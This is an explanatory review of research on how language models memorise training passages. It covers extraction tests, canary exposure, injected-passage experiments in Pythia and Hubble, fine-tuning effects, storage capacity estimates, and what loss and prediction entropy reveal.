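# How language models memorise training passages, and what their internal states reveal

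## What does it mean for a language model to have memorised a passage?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each batch so that the words that came next become more probable. The finished model contains the weights but no file of the writing. Even so, it will sometimes reproduce a stretch of its training text word for word, and researchers call this memorisation.

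In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT, given the opening of a Times article, would continue it for hundreds of words with only scattered changes (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). Privacy researchers worry about the same behaviour, because training text contains phone numbers and other personal details. Both concerns depend on what the model's weights store, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how a model produces text.

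### How a model predicts the next word

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, the MIT licence, a short legal notice that programmers attach to free software, opens with "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person obtaining a copy". After training on a lot of code, a model given "Permission is hereby" will assign "granted" a far higher probability than any other token. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token every time, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

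The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it, so it shrinks quickly as the continuation gets longer. A model that gives each of 32 correct tokens a probability of 0.9 has about a 3% chance of producing all 32 by sampling, but greedy decoding produces them every time.

Loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that came next. It is the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability, in units called nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) measured the loss of Pythia-70M, the smallest of a family of open research models. Its loss on the MIT licence was 0.62 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 54% for the right token. Its loss on a Wikipedia passage about Python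 was 3.75 nats per token, which corresponds to about 2%. Given the licence's opening words, the model reproduces the start of the licence almost verbatim.

Prediction entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens, regardless of which token is correct. It equals −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 10.8 nats when 50,000 tokens share it equally. Entropy can be low even when loss is high. For example, suppose a model has memorised a licence that says "Permission is hereby granted" and is given an altered copy that says "Permission is hereby refused". At the last word, the model will put most of its probability on "granted", which gives low entropy but high loss.

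### Layers, heads and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. Pythia-70M has six. For each token the model holds a vector of numbers, 512 of them in this case, and the vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Two kinds of component change it:

- An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. At "hereby", a head can bring in the fact that the sentence began with "Permission". Pythia-70M has eight heads in each layer.
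- A feed-forward block, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on one token's vector at a time and transforms what is already there.

The attention heads and the MLP each add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the hidden state after a layer equals the hidden state before it plus both outputs. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens it to an addressable memory, since components write information into parts of the stream and later components read it back. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "hereby" into probabilities for the next token. The prediction of "granted" therefore results from many small additions, and it is far from obvious which of them, if any, contain the memorised licence text.

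Researchers commonly examine the intermediate sums in two ways. The logit lens applies the final conversion to the hidden state of a middle layer, as if the model stopped there, and so shows the layer at which "granted" first becomes the top prediction. The tuned lens refines this method by first passing the hidden state through a learned correction. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but the logit lens did not.

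A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states, such as whether the text is memorised. A successful probe establishes only a correlation, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. A probe can also succeed for a trivial reason. Rupa and Andy's probes distinguished a single memorised string from a single paraphrase with perfect accuracy on every model by picking up on the different words.

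### The standard test

Most experiments test whether a model has memorised a passage by prompting it, without examining its internal states. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work follows. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain some *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* by greedy decoding when prompted with *p*. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model produces "555-6789" by greedy decoding when prompted with "My phone number is", then the number is extractable with four words of context.

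Carlini and colleagues required an exact match over 50 tokens, which averaged 25 words or 127 characters in their data. To save computing time, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) shortened the test for the Pythia models to a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation, and tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence. Much later research uses the resulting public lists of memorised sequences, which therefore come from about 3% of the text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) still describes prompting with a training prefix as the common way to evaluate memorisation.

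The test is easy to run and gives a clear result, but it undercounts memorised passages, because a poor prompt may make a model fail on a passage it has memorised. Carlini and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of their test sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. (Their sample deliberately favoured text with many copies, so neither figure is the share of the whole training set that the model could complete.) *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but got 824 digits right when the prompt gave the opening digits of e and then those of pi.

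Exact matching is also brittle. In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) re-ran the 32-token test on sequences from the published Pythia lists, and between 10% and 20% of them failed. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computer set-ups. One wrong token out of 32 changes a passage's label from "memorised" to "not memorised", even though the model is the same.

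Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for lawyers, instead define memorisation in terms of the model's weights. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Any means of reconstruction counts, including prompting. They call it extraction when a user sets out to obtain such a copy and succeeds, and regurgitation when the model outputs one, whatever the user intended. Both result from memorisation that already happened during training. A generated picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident does not count as memorisation, however recognisable he is, because the training data contain no such picture to copy.

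This account better captures what people mean by "memorised", but it is much harder to apply because no experiment can try every means of reconstruction. Researchers therefore measure extraction and treat it as a lower bound on memorisation. Some allow a few tokens to differ from the original, or compute the probability that the model would generate the passage instead of sampling once.

### Reciting, reconstructing, recollecting

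Passing the test can mean different things. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) used simple rules to sort the sequences on the Pythia lists into recitation, reconstruction and recollection. The MIT licence is in the recitation group, where software licences and web-page boilerplate are typical.

| Category | Rule | Example | Copies in training data | Share of memorised sequences, 70M model | Share, 6.9B model |
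|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies | A verse from First Corinthians | 175 | 88.1% | 84.3% |
| Reconstruction | The text repeats itself or counts upwards | The integers from 181 to 202 | 2 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Recollection | Neither of the above | Two verses from Luke on the "narrow door" | 4 | 4.5% | 12.5% |

The absolute numbers are more informative than the shares. Between the 70-million-parameter model and the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of recited sequences rose about fourfold, to 1.4 million. Reconstructed sequences less than doubled, while recollected ones rose more than elevenfold, from about 18,000 to 210,000. Small models already continue patterns nearly as well as large ones do, and larger models mostly differ in retaining more of the rarer text.

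The cut-off of six copies is a convention, but there are reasons for it. Perplexity, which is the average loss expressed on another scale, separates memorised from unmemorised sequences best at six copies and stops being useful for heavily duplicated text. Cut-offs of one and ten copies did no better. Recollection is the least secure category, because it contains whatever doesn't fit the other two. The verses from Luke have only four exact copies, but other translations of them must be common in the training data. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that in such cases the model has stored small differences between versions of a familiar text, which would be easier than memorising a new text from four copies.

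### Why counting to 50 proves little

Suppose a model receives "1, 2, 3" and correctly continues the list to 50. With commas, the list is roughly 100 tokens, which is long enough for the standard test, and it surely occurs in the training data, so it is extractable by the definition. But each step has only one sensible continuation, so a model that has learned to count will produce the list even if it never appeared in the training data.

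Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-Neo, an open model family trained on the text under test, and to GPT-2, whose training data came from a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences exactly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the sequences GPT-2 completed were number runs, repetitions of a few tokens or common phrases, which a model can predict without having memorised the passage. In pi, by contrast, the earlier digits don't suggest the next one, so a model that gets 824 digits right must be drawing on stored digits.

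A copy count isn't enough to tell recitation from reconstruction either. The reconstruction examples that Prashanth and colleagues print all have fewer than six copies. The integers from 1 to 50 almost certainly have more, so going by the count alone, they would be classed as recitation, like the MIT licence.

Less obvious patterns can also make output look memorised when it isn't. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe a prompt about liver enzymes that ends in the abbreviation "SGOT:". Pythia-6.9B continued it exactly as a training document does, spelling out the enzyme's name and going on to the next one. The continuation occurs once in the training data, so this looks like memorisation from a single exposure. But a copy of the model saved before it reached that document produced the same output, apparently because it had already learned medical abbreviations and their expansions.

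Each case requires a comparison with a model that was not trained on the passage, or with text that the model was not trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) made the second comparison for OLMo 2 32B, a larger open model, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate from the later ones was 1.84%. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the latter came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. Longer continuations therefore rule out most lucky guesses in ordinary prose, but they don't help with a list of integers, which is predictable at any length.

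For these reasons, Cooper and colleagues now call a passage extractably memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives comparable text from outside its training data and produces it within a realistic number of attempts.

### Why small open models carry the research

All of this requires the training text, which the companies behind the largest models rarely publish. An outsider who gets a paragraph that seems memorised from a commercial chatbot can search the web for it, but cannot count its copies in the training data or find out when the model was trained on it.

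Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a set of models that removes these obstacles. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (individual weights). Each size has two versions, one trained on the Pile, a public collection of books, web pages, code and other text, and the other trained on the Pile without its near-duplicates. Within each version, every size was trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in all. The developers also published 154 saved copies, or checkpoints, of every model and a tool that recovers the exact contents of each training batch.

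A researcher can therefore look up the step at which a passage occurred and compare the checkpoints on either side of it, as the Stanford group did with the liver enzymes. They can also resume training from a checkpoint with one passage added, and keep a control model trained without it. Such work is more practical with small models because they need less computation. Carlini and colleagues estimated that testing every sequence in the Pile on a 6-billion-parameter model would take one graphics processor more than 30 years. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that memorisation studies used Pythia and GPT-Neo more than any other models. There are newer suites, including *Hubble* (2025), which was built for studying memorisation, but Eichin and colleagues were still working with Pythia in September 2026.

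Most of the detailed evidence comes from models far smaller than those in commercial use. Results from OLMo 2 suggest that memorisation also occurs in larger models. It is unclear whether it occurs in the same place, because the fourth layer of a six-layer network has no obvious counterpart in a much deeper one.

### Three pictures of storage

Researchers agree that the weights of Pythia-70M contain most of the opening of the MIT licence, but they disagree about how the weights store it. Their findings suggest three possibilities.

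**Clean storage** means that the passage is stored in components, or in directions of the hidden state, that can be separated from the rest of the model. Someone who found them could delete the licence without harming the model's ability to handle English and legal prose. The 2024 survey describes a training method, Memorization Sinks, designed to create this separation by isolating memorised content in dedicated neurons. This does not show whether ordinary training also produces it.

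**Entanglement** means that the model uses the same components to recite the passage and to process language in general. On this view, it predicts "charge" after "free of" largely through its general language ability, and stores only what that ability can't predict. Deleting the licence would then either damage other abilities or leave much of the text recoverable. The Stanford researchers take this view and call verbatim memorisation "intertwined" with a model's general capabilities.

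**Competition** means that something makes the memorised continuation less likely to win out over alternatives. It may occur during training, when updates from unrelated text make the licence less probable and further copies have to restore it. Eichin and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia for recited passages, while for recollected ones the effect of other text was close to neutral on average. Competition may also occur during prediction, when "hereby" has to be more probable than "required" and every other ordinary continuation of "Permission is". It is compatible with the other two pictures, because a passage could have its own neurons and still be less probable than another phrase.

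## How are test passages planted in a model, and which ones does it memorise?

To test any of these accounts, a researcher first needs to know why a model memorised a passage, and this cannot be determined from the MIT licence. The licence occurs many times in the training data, which should make it easier to memorise, but it also consists of stock legal phrases that a model can partly predict from other notices. Repetition and predictability usually go together in natural text, because the passages people copy most tend to be formulaic. *Hubble* describes this as a limit of studying finished models, since it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it occurred often.

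Injecting passages into the training data lets researchers separate the effect of repetition from how easy a passage is to predict. They choose texts that the training data do not otherwise contain and randomly decide how many copies of each to insert, with zero for some. This spreads easy and hard passages roughly evenly across the copy counts, so if the model reproduces the 64-copy passages more often than the 4-copy ones, the extra copies are the likely reason. A control model trained without the injected passages shows how well a model would have predicted them anyway.

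Random assignment balances difficulty only on average, so some researchers also measure it directly. For *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich measured how predictable each book excerpt was to a model that had never trained on it. They then sorted the excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810, with between 1 and 128 copies of each excerpt, so that every group had a similar mix of easy and hard text.

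### Canaries and exposure

The best-known injected text is the canary, a sentence containing a random secret. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result. Nothing in English makes 281265017 more likely than any other nine-digit number, so if the network gives it a much higher probability than the others, it must have learned the number from the canary.

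They measured this with a quantity called exposure. To calculate it, a researcher takes every secret that could have filled the gap, sorts them by the probability the model gives them, and finds the position, or rank, of the true one. Then

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

There are a billion nine-digit strings, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. The true number ranked first in the list, and log₂ of 1 is zero, so its exposure was about 29.9 bits, the highest possible. At rank 1,000 its exposure would have been about 19.9 bits. Halfway down the list, where a secret the model never saw would typically fall, it would have been 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need. The runner-up, 281265117, differs from the canary in one digit, and the network assigned it about a fifteenth of the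 canary's probability.

A secret can rank first and still not be extractable. After "The random number is", the network's most likely next digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. Exposure therefore detects weaker memorisation than the standard test does. In a companion experiment with a planted social security number, the same kind of network completed the number by greedy decoding only when the prompt included its first two to four digits.

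The number of copies needed varied widely between models. In an English–Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a single copy of a canary made it about 1,000 times more probable than chance, and four copies were enough for complete memorisation. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. It took 10,000 copies to make a canary about 1,000 times more probable than a random alternative, and the canary was still far from extractable. The two systems differ in many ways, but two plausible reasons for the gap are the amount of other text and the number of passes, or epochs, that training made through the data. Training usually makes many passes through a small data set, so the model sees a single copy many times.

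Training settings also affected memorisation. When five copies of an eight-word canary were planted in half a gigabyte of Wikipedia text, some versions of one model memorised it well enough for extraction, while others with similar accuracy on ordinary text memorised it much less. The models also memorised canaries early in training, long before they began to do worse on new text, so overtraining was not the cause. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) have since planted canaries in DNA sequences, in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, and found measurable memorisation in all four model designs they tried.

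### Random strings

A canary is random only in the gap, but Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained models on strings made entirely of random letters, such as "pwjqshtulrcxxlpe". Such a string has almost certainly never occurred in earlier training data, and a model can't use grammar or subject matter to predict it. The researcher can also set its length, alphabet and entropy exactly. Speicher and colleagues used alphabets of 2 to 26 letters and strings of up to 1,024 tokens, and usually presented each string 100 times to models including Pythia, Phi and Llama 2.

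Accuracy rose in two phases. First the models learned which letters occur in the string but not their order, so they did no better than random guessing among those letters, which is 50% accurate with two letters but only about 4% with 26. Pythia-1B reached this level after about eight presentations, and only then began to learn which letter belongs at which place. If memorisation were measured by counting correct tokens, half of a two-letter string would count as memorised before the model had memorised any of it.

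In the second phase, the models memorised the hardest-to-guess strings fastest, even though these contain more information. A string of 1,024 letters drawn evenly from an alphabet of 26 contains about 4,800 bits, while one drawn from two letters contains 1,024. The models memorised the 26-letter strings first, and Pythia-1B hadn't finished memorising the two-letter ones after 100 presentations. To test whether alphabet size was responsible, Speicher and colleagues kept all 26 letters but made "a" so common that the entropy dropped to that of a smaller alphabet. These strings were also easier to guess and slower to memorise, so the difference came from entropy rather than the number of letters.

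Larger models within a family memorised faster. Longer strings took longer to memorise, but only if the extra letters were new. Repeating a short random string made the text longer but no harder to memorise, because the model could copy from the earlier repetition. Mixing the strings with Wikipedia text, which is closer to real training, slowed memorisation, but it still went through the same two phases.

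By about the thirtieth presentation of a 26-letter string, Pythia-1B could predict nearly every letter from the letters just before it, using a stretch less than a tenth of the string's length. It could do this even when the researchers replaced everything earlier with fresh random letters, but accuracy fell when they replaced it with a single repeated letter. The model relied on a short exact cue together with more general information about what kind of string it was in.

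Memorising one random text also evidently makes a model quicker to memorise the next. Pythia-1B needed 29 epochs to memorise its first 26-letter string almost perfectly, but only 8 after it had memorised 15 others, although it lost much of the earlier strings along the way. The speed-up matters for any experiment that plants many canaries at once.

### Passages, biographies and tests in Hubble

Random strings give clean results, but hardly anyone writes text like that. *Hubble* applies the same logic to ordinary documents in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model has a standard version, trained only on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text, and a perturbed version, trained on the same text in nearly the same order with extra documents added.

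The additions included passages from popular and obscure books, recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, chat logs, and questions from tests used to compare models. The developers randomly assigned each item to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They inserted every copy whole, between two existing documents, so that it looked like any other part of the training data. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched an inserted text, because extra copies would have made the count wrong. The additions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller collection, and the perturbed models did no worse on general tasks.

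One way to measure the effect of repetition is to count how often an inserted passage has a lower loss than a passage from the same source that was not inserted. Chance would give 50%. For obscure books in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the figure was 54% with one copy, 56% with four, 73% with sixteen and 99.6% with sixty-four, so this test barely detected a single copy. Other material was easier to memorise. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on less text, prompts containing most of a biography recovered the remaining personal details almost every time after 16 copies, and the model showed signs of having memorised some test questions after one.

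The other comparisons gave these results:

- **Model size.** The 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter one at the same number of copies, and the effect of copies became measurable sooner.
- **Data size.** With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion. The larger collection both makes each passage a smaller share of the text and puts more text between its copies, so the comparison does not show which of these matters.
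- **Timing.** When all copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them, because it forgot them later. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout.

A book's popularity made little difference, even though the web surely has more text about popular books. WinoGrande, a set of test questions, consists of short puzzles in which changing a word or two changes the answer. After training on some of the puzzles, models did worse on altered versions of them than on puzzles they had never seen. The models seem to have learned to associate answers with familiar wording, which hurt their performance when the wording changed slightly.

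The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) combines these results with the Stanford group's injection experiments on Pythia, and concludes that verbatim memorisation requires substantial repetition. The evidence supports this for passages scattered through a huge training set. But four copies were enough in the small translation model, so there is no fixed number of copies at which models start to memorise a text.

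### How fine-tuning changes the count

In October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Unmasking the Secret Code* how much a canary's result depends on the surrounding design. They studied fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a request with the desired reply. The loss counts only the reply's tokens, although the model can use the request to predict them.

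In one study, each canary contained a four-digit code that the model had to write at the end of its reply. The request showed the code in one version and "[redacted]" in the other, where the model could learn the code only by associating it with the rest of the request, such as a customer's name. After training, the researchers hid the code in both versions and measured exposure, which can be at most 13.29 bits with 10,000 possible codes.

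OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was trained to sort bank customers' queries. When the training requests showed the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances, which is close to chance. When the code was hidden, the median reached the maximum by 16 appearances. The model trained with the code visible had learned to copy it from the request. It couldn't produce the code without seeing it, and when the researchers put a different code in the request, it copied that one every time.

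A likely explanation is that copying already makes the loss on the code very small, so training changes the weights little. Several experiments in which the request contained the code in a disguised form, such as binary, support this. Exposure generally fell between that of the visible and hidden versions, and the harder it was to work out the code from the request, the more the model tended to memorise it. If the same holds in ordinary training, a model should memorise less of a passage whose words can be worked out from their context, but these experiments covered only artificial codes in fine-tuning.

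With the codes hidden, exposure rose with the number of appearances, as expected. In Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of about 4 bits, and codes that appeared sixteen times usually reached the maximum. The effect of timing was more complicated. The table gives the median exposure in GPT-OSS-20B for codes that appeared eight times, all within one part of training.

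| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling towards the end | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

The learning rate sets how far each batch of text moves the weights. When it stayed constant, later canaries left a stronger trace, as in *Hubble*. When it fell towards the end, as it does in much real training, the last canaries barely changed the weights, and earlier ones left the stronger trace. The same reversal occurred in all four models that the researchers trained on screenshots, with the peak learning rate held equal. Later text is therefore memorised better only if the learning rate is still high enough when the model trains on it.

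A code's exposure also depended on how often the other canaries appeared. Among bank queries, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every canary appeared four times. The median rose to the maximum of 13.29 when some of the other canaries appeared more often. This fits what Speicher and colleagues found, since a model that has just memorised several codes may be quicker to memorise another. In *Hubble*, models trained with only one kind of insertion behaved like models trained with all of them. The two results may not conflict, because *Hubble* compared different kinds of text, which made up less than a thousandth of the training data. In the bank experiment, 64 canaries appearing 16 times each made up about a tenth of the examples, and all had the same format.

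Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low measured memorisation under one design is weak evidence of safety under another. The same caution applies to research on storage, because two groups can plant the same passage the same number of times and only one of their models may memorise it.

### How many earlier tokens fix the next one?

*Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026), proposes that a random string can be easier to memorise than a more predictable one because its correct continuation is easier to identify. In a phone book, a rare surname is enough to find a number, but for Smith a caller also needs a first name and perhaps a street. Similarly, one distinctive word may be enough for a model to identify the passage, while several common words may identify it only in combination.

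The thesis defines K-arity as the number of earlier tokens jointly needed to determine the next one. To test its effect, Álvarez Lucendo built artificial sequences in which a fixed table determined each later token from one, two or three earlier ones. Small GPT-2-style models were trained on these sequences until they could reproduce every one. The models memorised sequences with K = 1 first, then K = 2, then K = 3. Another experiment varied which earlier tokens determined the next one. Models learned fastest when the previous token and the position were enough, more slowly when they also needed a token at a fixed place, and slowest when that place kept changing.

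The harder sequences in these experiments also contain more to store, which could by itself explain why the model memorises them more slowly. With a vocabulary of 100 and 50 later positions, a rule that depends on the previous token and the position has at most 5,000 entries. Making the rule depend on one more token raises the limit to 500,000.

A further experiment avoids that problem. Álvarez Lucendo made five sets of sequences with the same kind of random ending and openings that each carried 240 bits of information. In one set the opening had 120 tokens from a vocabulary of 4, and in another it had 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. Models memorised the endings faster when the openings were short and made of distinctive tokens. With a vocabulary of 4, two sequences have the same token at any given position a quarter of the time, so the model must combine many positions to tell them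 apart, whereas one or two are usually enough with a vocabulary of 1,024. Shorter openings also give the model fewer tokens to search, which may explain part of the effect.

The same reasoning could explain the results with random letters. Singling out one place among 1,024 takes at least ten letters from a two-letter alphabet, but only three from a 26-letter one. Speicher and colleagues suggested something similar, but one of their results counts against it. When they made short stretches of a string more predictive of the next letter, without changing how often each letter occurred, the string did not become easier to memorise. Identifying the passage may be only part of the difficulty.

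In the thesis, Álvarez Lucendo found no effect on natural text. Models memorised Wikipedia passages with a unique word at a fixed place at nearly the same rate as passages without one. Translating the openings, adding an identifying token, or training on each passage together with nine paraphrases of it made no clear difference either. Álvarez Lucendo suggests that either ordinary prose has so many clues that adding or removing one hardly matters, or the theory does not apply to prose at all. The first explanation is plausible, since a 50-token opening will often contain several rare words or unusual combinations. But if it is right, the experiment could hardly have detected an effect. For now, the evidence for the theory comes from artificial sequences in models of 6 million and 24 million parameters.

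### How much can a model store?

Researchers have also used random text to measure how much a model can memorise in total. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with between half a million and 1.5 billion parameters. To measure capacity, they trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048.

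The measurement works by compression. Without a trained model, encoding one such token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and encoding a whole sequence takes 704 bits. With a model that gives the right token a probability *p*, encoding that token takes −log₂ *p* bits. If training raises that probability to 0.9 for every token, the sequence takes only about 10 bits, and the other 694 must be in the model's weights. Adding up these reductions over all the sequences gives the total that the model has memorised.

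As Morris and colleagues increased the number of sequences, the total rose and then stopped rising. The level at which it stopped was proportional to the size of the model, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model of 70 million parameters, such as Pythia-70M, that gives

70,000,000 × 3.6 = 252 million bits, or about 31.5 megabytes.

This would be enough for about 358,000 of the random sequences, or 23 million tokens. Pythia-70M was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The calculation extends a result from models of up to about 20 million parameters, so it is only a rough guide.

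The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is an upper limit on how much a model memorises across all its training passages combined, and a model trained on ordinary text should fall short of it. Random sequences have no shared patterns, so a model can lower its loss on them only by storing them. With real text, some of that capacity goes to grammar, facts and everything else that helps with many passages. Morris and colleagues point out that 3.6 is also a lower bound on what the weights could hold, because a better training method might fit more into them. Doubling the number of bits in each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

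Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers trained to memorise random labels, which would be about 7 megabytes for a 70-million-parameter model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model, and treats this as a lower bound because training was short. The figure seems to depend on the task and training as well as the network, so 31.5 megabytes is best read as the upper end of current estimates.

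Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. With a small training set, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the set grew, the share they could complete fell until it was hardly higher than for passages they had never seen.

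## What do loss and entropy reveal, and when do they mislead?

To judge whether a model has memorised a particular passage, which its total capacity doesn't reveal, researchers usually start with loss and prediction entropy. An open model provides both at every token, and neither requires the model to reproduce the passage exactly. Both are easy to misread, partly because "entropy" has two meanings in this literature.

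### Two meanings of entropy

Text entropy measures how varied the tokens in a piece of writing are, and anyone can calculate it by counting them, without a model. A string of letters drawn evenly from an alphabet of 26 has a text entropy of ln 26, or about 3.26 nats per letter, while a string drawn evenly from two letters has about 0.69. Prediction entropy is a property of a model at one point in a text, so training changes it but doesn't affect text entropy.

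In their experiments with random letters, Speicher and colleagues also tracked prediction entropy. Pythia-1B's entropy first rose to the highest value the alphabet allowed, as the model learned which letters occur, and then fell towards zero as it memorised their order. It rose at first because a model that doesn't know the letters' order predicts best by giving each of them equal probability. Rising entropy can therefore mean that a model is getting better at predicting a text.

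### A worked example

Suppose a model has read "Permission is" and considers only two continuations, "hereby" and "required". The text under test is the MIT licence, so "hereby" is correct.

| Probability of "hereby" (correct) | Probability of "required" | Loss (nats) | Prediction entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.91 | 0.10 |

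In the first row the model is confident and right, as it would be when reciting the licence, while in the last row it is equally confident but wrong. The entropy is the same in both, so only the loss separates recall from a confident error. When a model generates text freely, there may be no original to compare it with, and low entropy then shows only that the model assigns most of the probability to one token.

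Low loss is more informative because it limits the entropy. If the correct token has a probability of 0.98, the entropy cannot exceed about 0.31 nats, even if the model spreads the other 2% over 50,000 tokens. Entropy equals the average loss the model would have if the next token were drawn at random from its own predictions, so the model is overconfident about a passage whose loss is far above its entropy.

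The middle row shows what two rival continuations would look like at the output. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that rivals matter. It reports that models are less likely to memorise examples that share similar openings but continue in many different ways. However, an entropy of 0.69 can also occur without a close rival. A model that gives "hereby" a probability of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 equally among 40 tokens has the same entropy, and greedy decoding would pick "hereby" easily. To find rivals, a researcher has to compare the probabilities of the top two tokens. Even a tie doesn't show whether the rival comes from another memorised text or from ordinary usage.

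### Entropy where recitation begins

Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured prediction entropy in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training sequence, let it continue by greedy decoding, and scored the continuation by the share of its tokens that matched the original at the same position. They averaged the entropy at each position over 10,000 sequences and compared fully memorised sequences (every token right), half-memorised ones and unmemorised ones (every token wrong).

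Memorised sequences had lower entropy throughout, including in the prompt. At token 32, where generation began, entropy dropped for memorised and half-memorised sequences and jumped for unmemorised ones. The drop was smaller for fully memorised sequences than for half-memorised ones. Larger models had lower entropy overall. The change at token 32 shrank as model size increased in memorised text, but not in unmemorised text.

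The researchers chose token 32 as the position, and nothing in the text changes there, so the change at that token should not be read as the moment when the model switches to recitation. The way they formed the groups probably explains part of the effect. They defined a sequence as unmemorised if the model got the first generated token wrong, and models make more mistakes where they are uncertain. Chen and colleagues also found that the first token of an unmemorised continuation was on average much rarer in the training data than the last token of the prompt, which would raise entropy whether or not the model had memorised anything. This objection applies less to the lower entropy within the prompt, though that could still mean that memorised sequences are simply easier to predict.

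When a model starts reciting a memorised passage without such a prompt, entropy may instead be higher just beforehand. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found higher entropy over the five tokens before a recited span than at the start of runs with no recitation.

Loss doesn't cleanly separate memorised sequences from the rest either. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, points out that Prashanth and colleagues' memorised sequences tend to have lower loss, but that the two distributions overlap a lot. Plenty of text that the model has not memorised also has low loss.

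A change in loss is better evidence, provided there is a baseline. Potts presents an experiment by the researcher Jing Huang, who injected a passage once into the training of OLMo 2 7B. The loss on it fell from about 2.74 nats per token to 2.48 within roughly 25 training steps. It then crept back up, to between 2.50 and 2.55 for the rest of the 200 steps that Huang tracked, while the baseline stayed near 2.74. In terms of probability, the typical correct token went from about 6.5% to 8.4%. The standard extraction test would almost certainly miss a change that small, yet most of it was still there at the end. (The loss kept falling after the passage had gone by, probably because the training algorithm carries part of each update over into later steps.)

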